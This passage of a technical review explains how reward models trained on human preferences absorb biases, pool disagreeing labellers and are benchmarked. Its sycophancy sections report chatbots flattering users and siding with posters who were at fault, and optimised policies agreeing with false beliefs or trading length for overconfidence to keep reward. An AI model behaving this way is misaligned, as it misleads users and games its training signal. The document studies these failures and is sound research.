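Fein and colleagues compared answers that begin "The answer is…" with versions that begin "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The direct version should score higher when the answer is right and lower when it is wrong, because a hesitant wrong answer misleads less. All five reward models preferred direct wrong answers to hesitant wrong ones. Putting the hesitant words before the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%, so the models often scored a confident wrong answer above a hesitant correct one. For the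 tutor, this could lower the score of a reply such as "I'm not sure how you got two fifths. Can you show me?", which a good teacher might well say.

Some cues are harder to name, and a language model's writing style may be one of them. The same study measured how typical each reply was of each of ten language models, relative to the others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4 in either direction. Reward models may therefore favour the style of certain language models, perhaps because those models wrote much of the training data.

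### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter the user rather than give accurate answers or good advice. It differs from length because people often like it, so a reward model that gives agreement higher scores may be reproducing its labels correctly.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how people respond to sycophantic AI. They first tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined themselves in such a conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people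 discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot.

Participants rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return to the chatbot that gave them. After the live conversations, those who had used the supportive chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. So people gave higher ratings to replies that left them worse at judging their own conduct. These figures describe people, not reward models, and the participants judged advice about themselves, whereas a hired labeller usually judges a reply to somebody else.

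Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the replies, because that person shares the mistaken belief. Nobody has tested this yet. If they are right, votes from public sites where visitors judge replies to their own questions would favour agreement more than hired annotators' labels do.

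Their main result separates two stages. In the first, the labels determine whether the reward favours agreeing or correcting replies. If Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce the choice rates exactly, agreeing replies get a higher average score than correcting replies when the average log odds in their favour are positive. This may not hold even if labellers choose agreement in most comparisons. Suppose they compare one agreeing reply equally often with each of ten corrections, and choose agreement 60% of the time against nine ordinary corrections but only 1% of the time against an excellent tenth. They choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons, yet the average log odds are −0.09, so the corrections have the higher average score.

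Optimising the policy then amplifies any bias in the reward. Suppose the original policy gives two replies equally often, one agreeing with a false belief and one correcting it, and labellers choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time. The agreeing reply then scores 0.405 higher. By the formula for the best policy, the optimised policy agrees 60% of the time if the penalty weight β is 1 and 98% of the time if β is 0.1. If the original policy never agrees with the false belief, the optimised policy won't either.

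Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user states a false belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of many replies increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Optimisation can therefore make a policy more truthful where correcting replies score higher. However, one model they tested after full reinforcement learning agreed with false beliefs more often overall than its predecessor had.

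To test whether agreement with the user can override correctness, Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five reward models then scored the user's wrong answer above the correct one in 24% to 63% of cases. None of these studies measured labellers and reward models on the same replies, so it isn't clear how much of this came from the labels and how much from the network's tendency to rely on an easy cue. OpenAI blamed similar signals when it withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025.

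### Balancing and rewriting the pairs

The simplest remedy is to match the pairs on the cue. From the tutor's data, a developer could keep the 20 pairs in which the better reply is shorter and a random 20 of the 80 in which it is longer. Choosing the longer reply is then right half the time and no longer lowers the loss. This discards 60 pairs. Counting each of the first 20 pairs four times would keep all the data, but would also give any wrong labels among them four times the weight. Either way, the developer must know the cue and be able to measure it. Matching on length would not stop question marks from predicting every choice.

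Counterfactual rewrites change one thing about a reply and keep everything else the same. In a cue-only rewrite, the developer might add two friendly sentences to the guiding question and label the pair a tie. The loss for a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal, so these pairs train the network to ignore the padding. In a criterion-only rewrite, one reply might end "Which number could that be?" and the other "That number must be six." Length and tone hardly change, but the second reply leaves the pupil less to do, and the developer knows in advance which reply the teacher will choose. Adding both kinds of pair to the training set is a form of causal data augmentation.

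Cue-only rewrites work only for cues that somebody has already identified. Criterion-only rewrites also work against unknown cues, as long as the rewrite leaves them unchanged, but somebody has to understand the criterion well enough to break it on purpose. They also produce pairs of nearly identical replies, for which the training signal is weakest. Weighting these pairs by representation distance should be safer than doing so for ordinary close pairs, because their labels are reliable by construction. A language model usually does the rewriting and may change more than it was asked to, so people should check a sample.

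### Removing a cue after training

Fein and colleagues use cue-only rewrites on a finished reward model. They run the long and short versions of many correct solutions through the network and average the internal vectors of each group. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is a direction p that represents length. Before the last layer computes the score, they subtract the part of each reply's vector h that lies along it:

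new vector = h − α(p·h)p

When α is 1, the last layer receives no component along p. If a reply's vector extends 10 units along p and the last layer gives that direction a weight of 0.2, the reply's score drops by 2 points.

This reduced the reward models' length bias, whether they favored longer or shorter answers, and made them penalize hesitant answers less. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, the successor to RewardBench, was 70.1% before the change, 69.3% after removing length and 70.1% after removing hesitation. When the reward models were used to pick the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics questions, removing length raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. The change therefore does little harm, but it improves answer quality only slightly.

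The method works less well when a cue also carries useful information. The team had the reward models choose a "low", "medium" or "high" confidence label for each answer and measured how well the choice correlated with correctness. Removing the confidence directions completely raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one reward model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. Reducing agreement with mistaken users was even harder, because every removal that did so also had a drawback, such as reducing agreement with users who were right.

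Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every reply that endorses a false belief. In the example with two replies, this amount is 0.405, the whole score difference, and the policy returns to its starting rate of agreeing half the time. They haven't tested this correction, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. It requires a reliable detector of agreement and, for each prompt, knowledge of whether the user is wrong. This is feasible for a tutor, because a program can check the sum, but usually not when a user describes a quarrel.

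### Giving length its own score

Another approach uses a separate part of the model to score the cue. Training applies the ordinary loss to the sum of a quality score and a length score, and the developer then discards the length score. If two replies differ by 0.6 in length score and 0.2 in quality score, only the 0.2 remains. *CoLD* (2025), which corrects length bias in reward models for steps in mathematical reasoning, describes two earlier methods of this kind. One pairs a network meant to capture human intent with another that specialises in length bias. The other separates the two scores and then recombines them in proportions that depend on the question, since some questions need a long answer. When long replies are also better, all such methods have to decide how much of the difference to attribute to length and how much to quality, because the preference pairs don't determine this.

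Calibration can correct a reward model after training by estimating the average score of replies of about the same length and subtracting it from each reply's score. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested one such method on five reward models. Across a whole set of general prompts, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the four newer models now tended to give shorter replies higher scores, and for three of them the correlation was larger in size than before the correction. A correlation that mixes prompts is therefore a poor guide to what the policy will learn, because its replies compete only with other replies to the same prompt.

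### When the pressure moves to another cue

The crudest remedy is to penalize length while the policy trains. Lamparth and colleagues tried this on a 3B language model with an 8B reward model, at three penalty strengths with four training runs each. Without a penalty, training left the policy's stated confidence and factual accuracy unchanged. The strongest penalty shortened the average reply from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change.

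They call this reward bias substitution. Reward models already give lower scores to expressions of doubt, so cutting them shortens a reply without lowering its reward. A shorter reply also has less room to work out an answer, which may explain part of the lost accuracy. Sycophancy didn't change measurably in this experiment, although pressure for shorter replies could have increased it. In over 14,000 replies to posts whose authors readers had blamed, those that took the author's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest.

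Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs can't reveal such a shift. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a move to another cue and an overcorrection can all give identical results on the same test set, even if the testers know the true reward of every reply in it. The proof keeps the test set and the reward model the same and changes only the policy that training starts from. To tell the outcomes apart, developers have to train or select with the corrected reward, measure the quality of the resulting replies, and check whether other cues have increased. None of the 30 published remedies that the team surveyed had been evaluated in all these ways. Twelve were shown to improve the policy's replies, but their evaluations didn't include other cues. Five made replies worse in at least one setting, including Fein and colleagues' direction-removal method, which improved results for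 four reward models and worsened them for the fifth. The team recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, though this can't rule out a shift to a cue that isn't tracked.

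## One score for several people and several criteria

Even a reward model that ignored every surface cue would have to combine conflicting judgements. The teacher wants the tutor to ask a leading question, while a parent helping with homework late at night wants the worked solution. If both compare a reply that asks the question with one that gives the solution, they will choose differently, and neither will be mistaken. The reward model receives the prompt and the reply but no information about who is judging, so it gives each reply a single score for both people.

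Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model. The most obvious example is the labeller's identity. Others are the criterion the labeller applied, facts only the labeller knew, and lapses such as the uneven attention described earlier.

### How pooling treats a minority

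Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore makes the assistant mention the grant less often. This is slightly better for most customers and much worse for the students who can't afford college without the grant.

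Suppose reply A leaves the grant out and reply B explains it. Ninety customers prefer A by 0.5, ten prefer B by 6, and each of them chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model. Each of the ninety then picks A with probability σ(0.5), or 0.622, and each of the ten with probability σ(−6), or 0.002. The pooled share for A is

0.9 × 0.622 + 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.560

With one score per reply, the loss is lowest when the score difference implies a 0.560 probability that A is preferred, so A scores log(0.560/0.440), or 0.24, higher than B. But the average of the hundred individual differences is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 6 = −0.15, which favours B.

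The result would be the same if the ten customers preferred B by 60. They already pick B almost every time, so a stronger preference can't change their choices much. However strong their preference, B would get the higher score only if they made up about a fifth of the labellers.

Average utility isn't obviously the right target either. Using it means treating one person's 6 and another's 0.5 as values on the same scale. But these values are inferred from how consistently each person chooses, so a decisive person would count for more than a hesitant one who cares just as much. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Still, a developer who fits one score to everyone's labels has adopted some rule for weighing people against each other, usually without deliberately choosing it.

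### The rule is a voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this rule is the Borda count. In an election, the Borda count gives a candidate a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. For a reward model, a reply's Borda count is the average probability that labellers choose it over the other replies, and the fitted scores rank replies by this average.

The proof is short. At the lowest loss, the slope with respect to each reply's score is zero, which means that

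sum of σ(r_A − r_B) over all other replies B = sum of P(A over B) over all other replies B

If labellers compare A once with each rival, the left side is the number of wins the model predicts for A, and the right side is the number A actually gets. A reply with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so it also has more actual wins. The theorem assumes that labels are unlimited, all pairs are sampled equally and training can set each reply's score freely. A small penalty on large scores keeps them finite when one reply always wins.

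The Borda count follows the majority when there are two replies, but it can go against the majority when there are three. Suppose 60 teachers prefer a hint to a worked solution, and the solution to a vague reply ("Have another look!"), while 40 parents like the solution best. The table shows the results if the parents rank the hint second and if they rank it last.

| | Parents rank the hint second | Parents rank the hint last |
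|---|---|---|
| Hint chosen over solution | 60% | 60% |
| Hint chosen over vague reply | 100% | 60% |
| Solution chosen over vague reply | 100% | 100% |
| Average for the hint | 80% | 60% |
| Average for the solution | 70% | 70% |

In the last column, the solution gets the highest score, even though 60% of labellers still choose the hint over it. This result depends on a third reply that nobody likes best. If the developer seldom included that reply in comparisons, the hint would score highest again.

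The parents may really think the hint is worse than the vague reply, or they may have ranked it last to push its score down. Voters can often gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count. Hired labellers have little reason to do this, but users voting on a product they rely on might.

The Borda count does partly reflect how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it replaces each person's utility for a reply with that reply's percentile among the available replies. Parents who rank the hint below even the vague reply therefore lower its score more than parents who rank it second. But a difference that decides whether someone can go to college counts no more than a trivial one if the same number of replies fall in between.

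Pooling is harmless if people's deviations from the average are independent across replies and equally spread for every reply, because the fitted ranking then matches the ranking by average utility. Careless slips may roughly meet these conditions. The grant example doesn't meet the equal-spread condition, because customers' opinions vary far more about the reply that explains the grant than about an ordinary reply. The team also constructed a case in which the majority favours the reply with the higher average utility in every pair, yet the fitted ranking differs from the ranking by average utility.

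More labels of the same kind wouldn't help. A population in which everyone prefers A by 0.24 would choose A 56% of the time, just as the ninety and the ten do together, but average utility favours A only in the uniform population. The team proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

### Two criteria in one dataset

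A single labeller can also produce conflicting labels by applying different criteria at different times. Anthropic's public preference data contain this kind of conflict by design, because labellers chose the more helpful and honest reply for about half of the pairs and the less harmful reply for the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and a third on both.

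They tested these models on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each reward model scored a safe reply and a harmful one for every prompt.

| Training labels | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both halves preferred the harmful reply for a quarter of the prompts. Every label may have been correct by its labeller's criterion. But the harmful reply is often more helpful in the narrow sense of doing what the user asked, and the network had no input showing which criterion applied.

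The team's remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each reply a range of values instead of one score. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a spread s for each reply, and the probability of a choice is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, the predicted share for A is 92%. If both spreads are 2, it is 64%. Replies that people judge inconsistently therefore end up with wide spreads, and unlike ordinary statistical uncertainty, this spread doesn't vanish with more data.

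The method detected the conflict even though the data did not record which criterion each label reflected. When the team trained it on helpfulness labels alone, differences between replies explained 89% of the variation in value, compared with 77% for harmlessness labels alone and 53% for both together. A second version of the method, which assigns probabilities to a grid of possible values, showed the same drop.

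The team scored each reply by a value near the bottom of its range, the 1st percentile, so a reply that does badly by either criterion gets a low score. This reduced the share of prompts where the harmful reply won from 30.5% to 20.3% in the first version and from 32.1% to 13.4% in the second. Accuracy on helpfulness pairs fell by two points in the first version and didn't change in the second. Without this cautious scoring, both versions preferred harmful replies more often than the ordinary reward model did.

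This kind of caution could hurt the students who need the grant. An explanation of the grant also has a wide spread, because a few people value it highly and most find it slightly annoying. A developer who penalises spread may remove the explanation along with the harmful answers. The spread shows that people disagree or criteria conflict, but someone still has to read the replies and decide what to do about it.

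### Preferences that run in a circle

Pooling can also produce choices that no ranking fits. Suppose one teacher ranks three replies A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each teacher is consistent, but two out of three choose A over B, two out of three choose B over C, and two out of three choose C over A. Political theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. The same thing can happen with one teacher who has three criteria that produce these rankings and uses a different one for each comparison.

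Each reply beats the next with odds of 2 to 1, so the three log odds add up to 3 log 2, or 2.08. The score differences of any reward model add up to zero:

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

The model does best by giving all three replies the same score and predicting 50% for each pair. Its average loss is then 0.057 nats, or 0.082 bits, higher than that of a model that predicts two thirds. More seriously, the reward model treats the replies as equally good, even though every teacher had a clear favourite.

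Replacing the logistic curve with another one doesn't help. Fang and colleagues explain that all models based on a score difference have a property called strong stochastic transitivity. If people choose A over B and B over C at least half the time, such a model must predict that they choose A over C at least as often as they choose A over B or B over C, whichever is more frequent.

Xing measured how cyclic public votes on the Arena site are, comparing chatbots instead of single replies. After removing ties and pairs of chatbots with fewer than 100 decisive votes, he had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 chatbots. He split the log odds for these pairs into a part that can be reproduced by giving each chatbot a score and a cyclic part that can't, as when A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The cyclic part accounted for 4.2% of the total squared log odds.

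Chance alone would produce some circularity, so Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from the best-fitting scores, where any circularity is noise. The average share was 2.5%, and only 0.8% of simulations produced a share as large as the real one. The votes therefore contain preferences that no single score can represent, but the effect is small. The best set of scores loses 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after a rough correction for noise, compared with 0.082 in the circle of three teachers.

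The evidence is also somewhat fragile. Ties made up 31% of the original votes, and counting each as half a win for both sides weakened the result to p = 0.06. No single trio of chatbots stood out. Since the votes come from many people asking different questions, pooling them could produce the circles as easily as uneven attention could.

Circles may still matter for reward models. Combining votes on different questions may hide circles among the replies to one prompt, and those are the replies a reward model has to rank. A small average loss can also hide a large loss on a few comparisons. By the earlier calculation for rare criteria, a network that entirely misses a criterion deciding one pair in 150 loses about 0.0034 bits per comparison, averaged over all pairs.

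### Better features can expose more disagreement

Some errors that look like disagreement disappear when the network gets better features. For example, teachers' preferences look inconsistent when the reward model can't represent how many hints have failed, and adding that feature removes the inconsistency. But no feature of the prompt or reply will resolve the disagreement between the teacher and the tired parent. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separate these two sources of error mathematically.

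They start from the excess loss, which is the reward model's cross-entropy minus the lowest value that any predictor could reach by knowing the true choice rate for every pair. They prove that

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss arises when the network maps different replies to the same internal vector, so it can only predict an average of their choice rates. The agreement cost is the remaining gap between those averages and the rates implied by the reward model's scores. This gap can persist even with the best possible single score for each reply.

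The paper's example is the circle with odds of 2 to 1, in which each reply has two yes-or-no features. For the tutor, reply A could ask a question, reply B could name the common denominator, and reply C could do both. If the network represents only whether a reply asks a question, A and C get the same vector and therefore the same score. Labellers choose A over B two thirds of the time and C over B one third of the time, so the two rates average one half. The excess loss is 0.057 nats per pair, all of it embedding loss.

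With the other feature as well, the network can distinguish all three replies, so the embedding loss drops to zero. But the choices still form a cycle, and the best-fitting scores are still equal. The excess loss is still 0.057, now entirely agreement cost, so a developer who improved the network this way would see no benefit.

Dong and colleagues prove that adding features never increases the average squared error from merging replies, which sets a lower bound on the embedding loss. Adding features also never reduces the lower bound on the agreement cost, because finer distinctions reveal more preference cycles. The actual agreement cost can be higher than this bound, so the proof doesn't show that the cost itself rises with every added feature.

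The team ran experiments with simulated annotators, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot replies. They grouped items by a growing number of dimensions of a text embedding and fitted one score to each group. As the theory suggests, adding dimensions lowered the embedding loss and raised the agreement cost. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. The team didn't train a reward model built on a language model.

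A reward model can always ignore an extra feature, so with an exact fit to the same comparisons, adding features can't raise the lowest possible total loss. The increases in total loss must have another cause, such as scores that training hadn't fully fitted, so they shouldn't be read as advice to use coarser features. For DPO, the team kept the policy fixed and averaged its implied scores within each group without refitting them, which could also raise the total.

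The split is more useful for choosing a remedy. Better features can reduce the embedding loss, while the agreement cost that remains after a good fit calls for more than one score. Continued training doesn't reliably fix either problem. In one simulation that repeatedly refitted the reward and shifted the data towards high-scoring replies, the total excess loss rose over ten rounds.

### Separate scores for separate people

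The direct remedy for disagreement between people is to tell the reward model who is judging. It then predicts

P(A over B for person z) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

For the admissions assistant, the score difference could be 0.5 for most customers and −6 for students who need the grant. Developers rarely have a label for each type of person, so *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) treats z as a latent variable, a hidden quantity that the network infers. Both the reward model and the policy then depend on z, so different people can get different replies.

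Each person must make enough choices for the network to infer z. Suppose a new customer has a 10% chance of belonging to the minority. One choice of B over A raises this to only 23%, because customers in the majority also pick B 38% of the time. Five such choices in a row raise it to 93%. If one comparison in twenty concerns financial aid, each customer must label about 100 comparisons to provide those five choices. A personalised reward model therefore needs more labels from each person to recognise a subtler objective.

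Statisticians call a population of several types a mixture, so the ninety customers and the ten form a mixture with two components. Fang and colleagues describe Bradley-Terry mixtures as notoriously hard to analyse, and many researchers have recently studied when the data determine the types at all. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that determining the types requires ternary preferences, which are preferences among three replies.

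Anonymous pairwise comparisons aren't always enough to tell two populations of labellers apart. Suppose half the labellers rank three replies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if people ranked the replies at random. Rankings of all three replies can distinguish the two populations, because B never comes first in the divided population but comes first a third of the time in the random one.

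Developers can reduce the data each group needs by starting from a shared model. In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a general reward model and then fine-tuned it separately for academia, business, entertainment, and literature and art. Adding more general preference data, and training the network to imitate preferred replies as well as score them, helped it keep its general ability. The team had ChatGPT answer as a practitioner in each field and automatically counted the field's own reply as the preferred one, which gave them 52,000 pairs without any labels from real practitioners. Such data can test whether a network learns four distinct styles, but can't establish that it has learned what people in those fields want.

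### Reusing directions in the network

Personalisation needs less computation if the network stays fixed and training only learns how to combine a set of ready-made scores. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, obtained such scores from 550,000 ordinary preference pairs. They subtracted the rejected reply's internal vector from the chosen one's, then applied principal component analysis to the differences. This finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction can serve as the last layer of a reward model.

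To adapt to a new user, the method measures each direction's cross-entropy loss on a few pairs the user has labelled. A direction's weight is proportional to exp(−loss), so two directions with losses of 0.3 and 0.9 would get weights of 0.65 and 0.35. The team weighted 100 directions using five labelled pairs for each of five qualities, such as humour or scientific rigour, and fifteen for each RewardBench category. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. "Random directions" is the better of two versions that weighted random directions in the same way.

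| Network and test | Single score | Random directions | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, five qualities | 71.4 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| Llama 8B, five qualities | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.1 |
| Gemma 2B, RewardBench | 73.3 | 78.7 | 81.4 |
| Llama 8B, RewardBench | 87.1 | 86.8 | 88.5 |

For the small network and the five qualities, random directions achieved about 70% of the improvement, so most of the benefit came from adapting to the user's pairs rather than from the choice of directions. Each "user" was a benchmark category with one consistent quality to detect, whereas a real person applies several criteria at once and sometimes makes mistakes. The results were unstable with only three labelled pairs.

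This method seems poorly suited to subtle objectives. Swapping the chosen and rejected replies reverses a difference vector but leaves it on the same line, so the labels have little influence on which directions the analysis finds. It finds the ways replies differ most, whether or not people care about them. In the earlier example, the tutor's replies differed by 10 along the direction for length and by 1 along the one for work left to the pupil. If that is typical, length has 100 times the variance, and the direction for the pupil's work could easily fall outside the first 100 of the small network's 2,048.

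*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains several scores together. Its reward model for simulated robots has four "experts", parts of the network that each score a clip of the robot's behaviour in a different way. Another part, the gate, sets each expert's weight based on the clip. A penalty on unequal average weights keeps the gate from always relying on one expert.

The team trained the model on crowdsourced labels, used its rewards to train robots and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. In walking, maze navigation and object handling, the model had the best average result of the four methods they compared, although it wasn't the best on every task. One of the other methods was nearly the same network with a single expert, so the extra experts probably helped.

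But the gate's input includes only the clip, not who judged it. If one annotator wants a smooth walk and another a fast one, the model still gives each clip the same score for both. The experts make that score more flexible, which can reduce what Dong and colleagues call the embedding loss, but they can't represent a disagreement about the same two clips or preferences that form a circle.

### Separate scores for separate criteria

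When the conflict is between criteria, a developer can ask labellers about each one and train a separate score for it. One output of the network could predict which reply leaves the pupil more to do, and another could predict which is friendlier. Each output has its own cross-entropy loss, and the total score is a weighted sum of the outputs. Because each criterion has its own label, the others can't outweigh a rare or subtle one when a labeller compares two replies.

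This requires more labels for each pair. Luo and colleagues point out that detailed annotation is expensive and that labels from a language model can introduce biases. To reuse old data, developers need to know which criterion each labeller applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that often nobody has recorded this, for example when labellers interpret the same instructions differently.

Choosing the weights is hard because the scores don't measure importance. Suppose 95% of labellers agree on which of two replies is friendlier, but only 65% agree on which leaves more for the pupil to do. The score differences are then 2.94 and 0.62. With equal weights, friendliness counts almost five times as much because it is easier to judge. A teacher who thinks the pupil's work matters more would have to give it nearly five times the weight just to make the two criteria count equally.

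*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats the preferences of different groups as separate objectives instead of fixing the weights in advance. The method looks for Pareto-optimal policies, which can't be made better for one group without becoming worse for another. This rules out replies like "Have another look!", which teachers and parents both like less than the solution. But a policy that always gives hints and one that always gives solutions are both Pareto-optimal, so somebody still has to choose between them or find out which kind of user is asking.

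### Predicting choices without a score

A general preference model takes both replies as input and outputs the probability that people choose one over the other, instead of giving each reply a single score. It can therefore predict a probability of two thirds for each preference in a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no reward model can do.

The policy then has no score to maximise. Xing describes work that treats training as a game between policies and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* takes this approach. For the even circle, the equilibrium policy gives each reply a third of the time.

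The solution is less obvious when preferences form a circle but differ in strength. Suppose people choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time. A reward model ranks A highest because A has the best average win rate, 65%. But a policy that always gives A would lose to one that always gives C. At equilibrium, the policy gives C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth each. This mixture is hard to beat, but that doesn't show that users are better off with it.

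Training also becomes harder because the opponent changes as the policy improves. Picking the best of 64 replies takes 64 scores from a reward model, but comparing every pair takes 2,016 predictions. If the circular part of people's preferences is as small as in the Arena votes, the extra effort may not be worthwhile.

Dropping the score also doesn't help a minority if the developer pools their labels with everyone else's. A general preference model trained on the choices of the hundred admissions customers would correctly predict that 56% choose the reply without the grant. Because that is a majority, the equilibrium policy would never mention the grant.

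## How the loss of subtle preferences shows in tests and in use

To find out what a reward model has learned, developers usually start with its accuracy on held-out pairs of replies. If those pairs carry ordinary preference labels, disagreement between labellers limits what the result can show. In *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) put the ceiling on accuracy for some older public test sets at 60% to 70% for this reason. They built a benchmark from pairs where one reply is better for a checkable reason, such as a bug or a factual error in the other reply, so a good reward model should get every pair right.

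### How the general benchmarks build their pairs

RewardBench has 2,985 prompts in four categories, each with one chosen and one rejected reply. Many of the Chat pairs are easy, such as a reply from GPT-4 Turbo paired with one from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model. In Chat Hard, many of the rejected replies are well written but answer a slightly different question. The Safety pairs test whether the reward model prefers a refusal over a harmful answer, and an answer over a refusal when a question sounds alarming but is harmless. The Reasoning pairs compare correct code with buggy code, and reference solutions to math problems with a language model's wrong ones.

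When the better reply comes from a stronger model, a reward model can pass the test by recognising that model's style. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, avoided this by having GPT-4o write nearly all the replies, good and bad. For chat questions, they had it insert a factual error into its own correct answer, and people checked that the error was there. For code and mathematics, they sampled many answers and kept one correct and one incorrect.

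One of their examples is a one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat. The correct version describes the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and the wrong version replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model that was among the best of 2024 scored them 4.48 and 4.47, which under the Bradley-Terry model means a 50.2% chance that people choose the correct one. A third version, which repeated the error and added a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored higher than both, at 4.66.

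To measure this effect of style, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite every reply in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold type. In the chat category, the concise replies average 40 tokens and the detailed ones more than 350. Pairing each version of the correct reply with each version of the wrong one gives nine pairs for each prompt.

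| | Wrong reply concise | Wrong reply detailed | Wrong reply detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reply concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Correct reply detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Correct reply detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average of any reward model tested in 2024, at 70.1%, but it did worse than guessing on the Hard pairs, where the wrong reply looked more thorough. It got 89.0% of the Easy pairs right, 74.7% of the Normal pairs and 46.6% of the Hard pairs. On Hard pairs in mathematics, it got only 28.4% right.

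*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes guessing less effective. For most of its 1,865 prompts, it gives the reward model four replies, only one of them correct, so guessing gets 25%. About 70% of the prompts come from previously unpublished real conversations. One of the six domains, precise instruction following, adds a requirement such as "Answer without the letter u", and a program checks which replies obey it. Another, Ties, contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, by a margin larger than any gap among the right answers.

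### The best scores in 2026

Nearly perfect scores on the original RewardBench are now weak evidence of a reward model's quality. A 70-billion-parameter reward model from INF Tech has a reported score of 95.0% on that benchmark, the highest of the five models in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). The same model scores 76.5% on RewardBench 2 and 75.4% on RM-Bench, according to *Skill-RM* (2026).

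The strongest reward models trained on comparisons are in Skywork-Reward-V2, a 2025 series whose developers selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. In the *Skill-RM* comparison, the eight-billion-parameter version scores 84.1% on RewardBench 2 and 92.8% on RM-Bench. *Skill-RM*'s own judge, a much larger language model that follows written evaluation procedures, has the highest average across three benchmarks in that comparison, with 85.0% on RewardBench 2 and 91.5% on RM-Bench. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) lists a Skywork-Reward-V2 model at 96.0% on RM-Bench overall and 93.5% on the Hard pairs.

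The Hard score has risen from below chance to above 90% with the same kind of loss. Ignoring style can't explain the whole gain. The overall score is the average of the three difficulty levels, so even if this model got every Easy pair right, its accuracy on Normal pairs must be at least 94.5%. Both replies in a Normal pair have the same style, so the network has to detect the error.

Familiarity with the material may explain some of this. RM-Bench takes its prompts from public collections that developers also use in other ways. The Skywork model scores lower on RewardBench 2, where most of the prompts were new, though there it also has to beat three rejected replies at once. Its results on RewardBench 2 are also uneven. Malik and colleagues measured 98.4% on Focus, where the wrong replies stray from the question, and 66.3% on precise instruction following. That last domain comes closest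 to a subtle objective, because a single word can break the requirement in an otherwise excellent reply. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that a judge that applies learned written criteria reached 81.9% on the same domain, 17.8 points more than the Skywork model, although the Skywork model did better on average.

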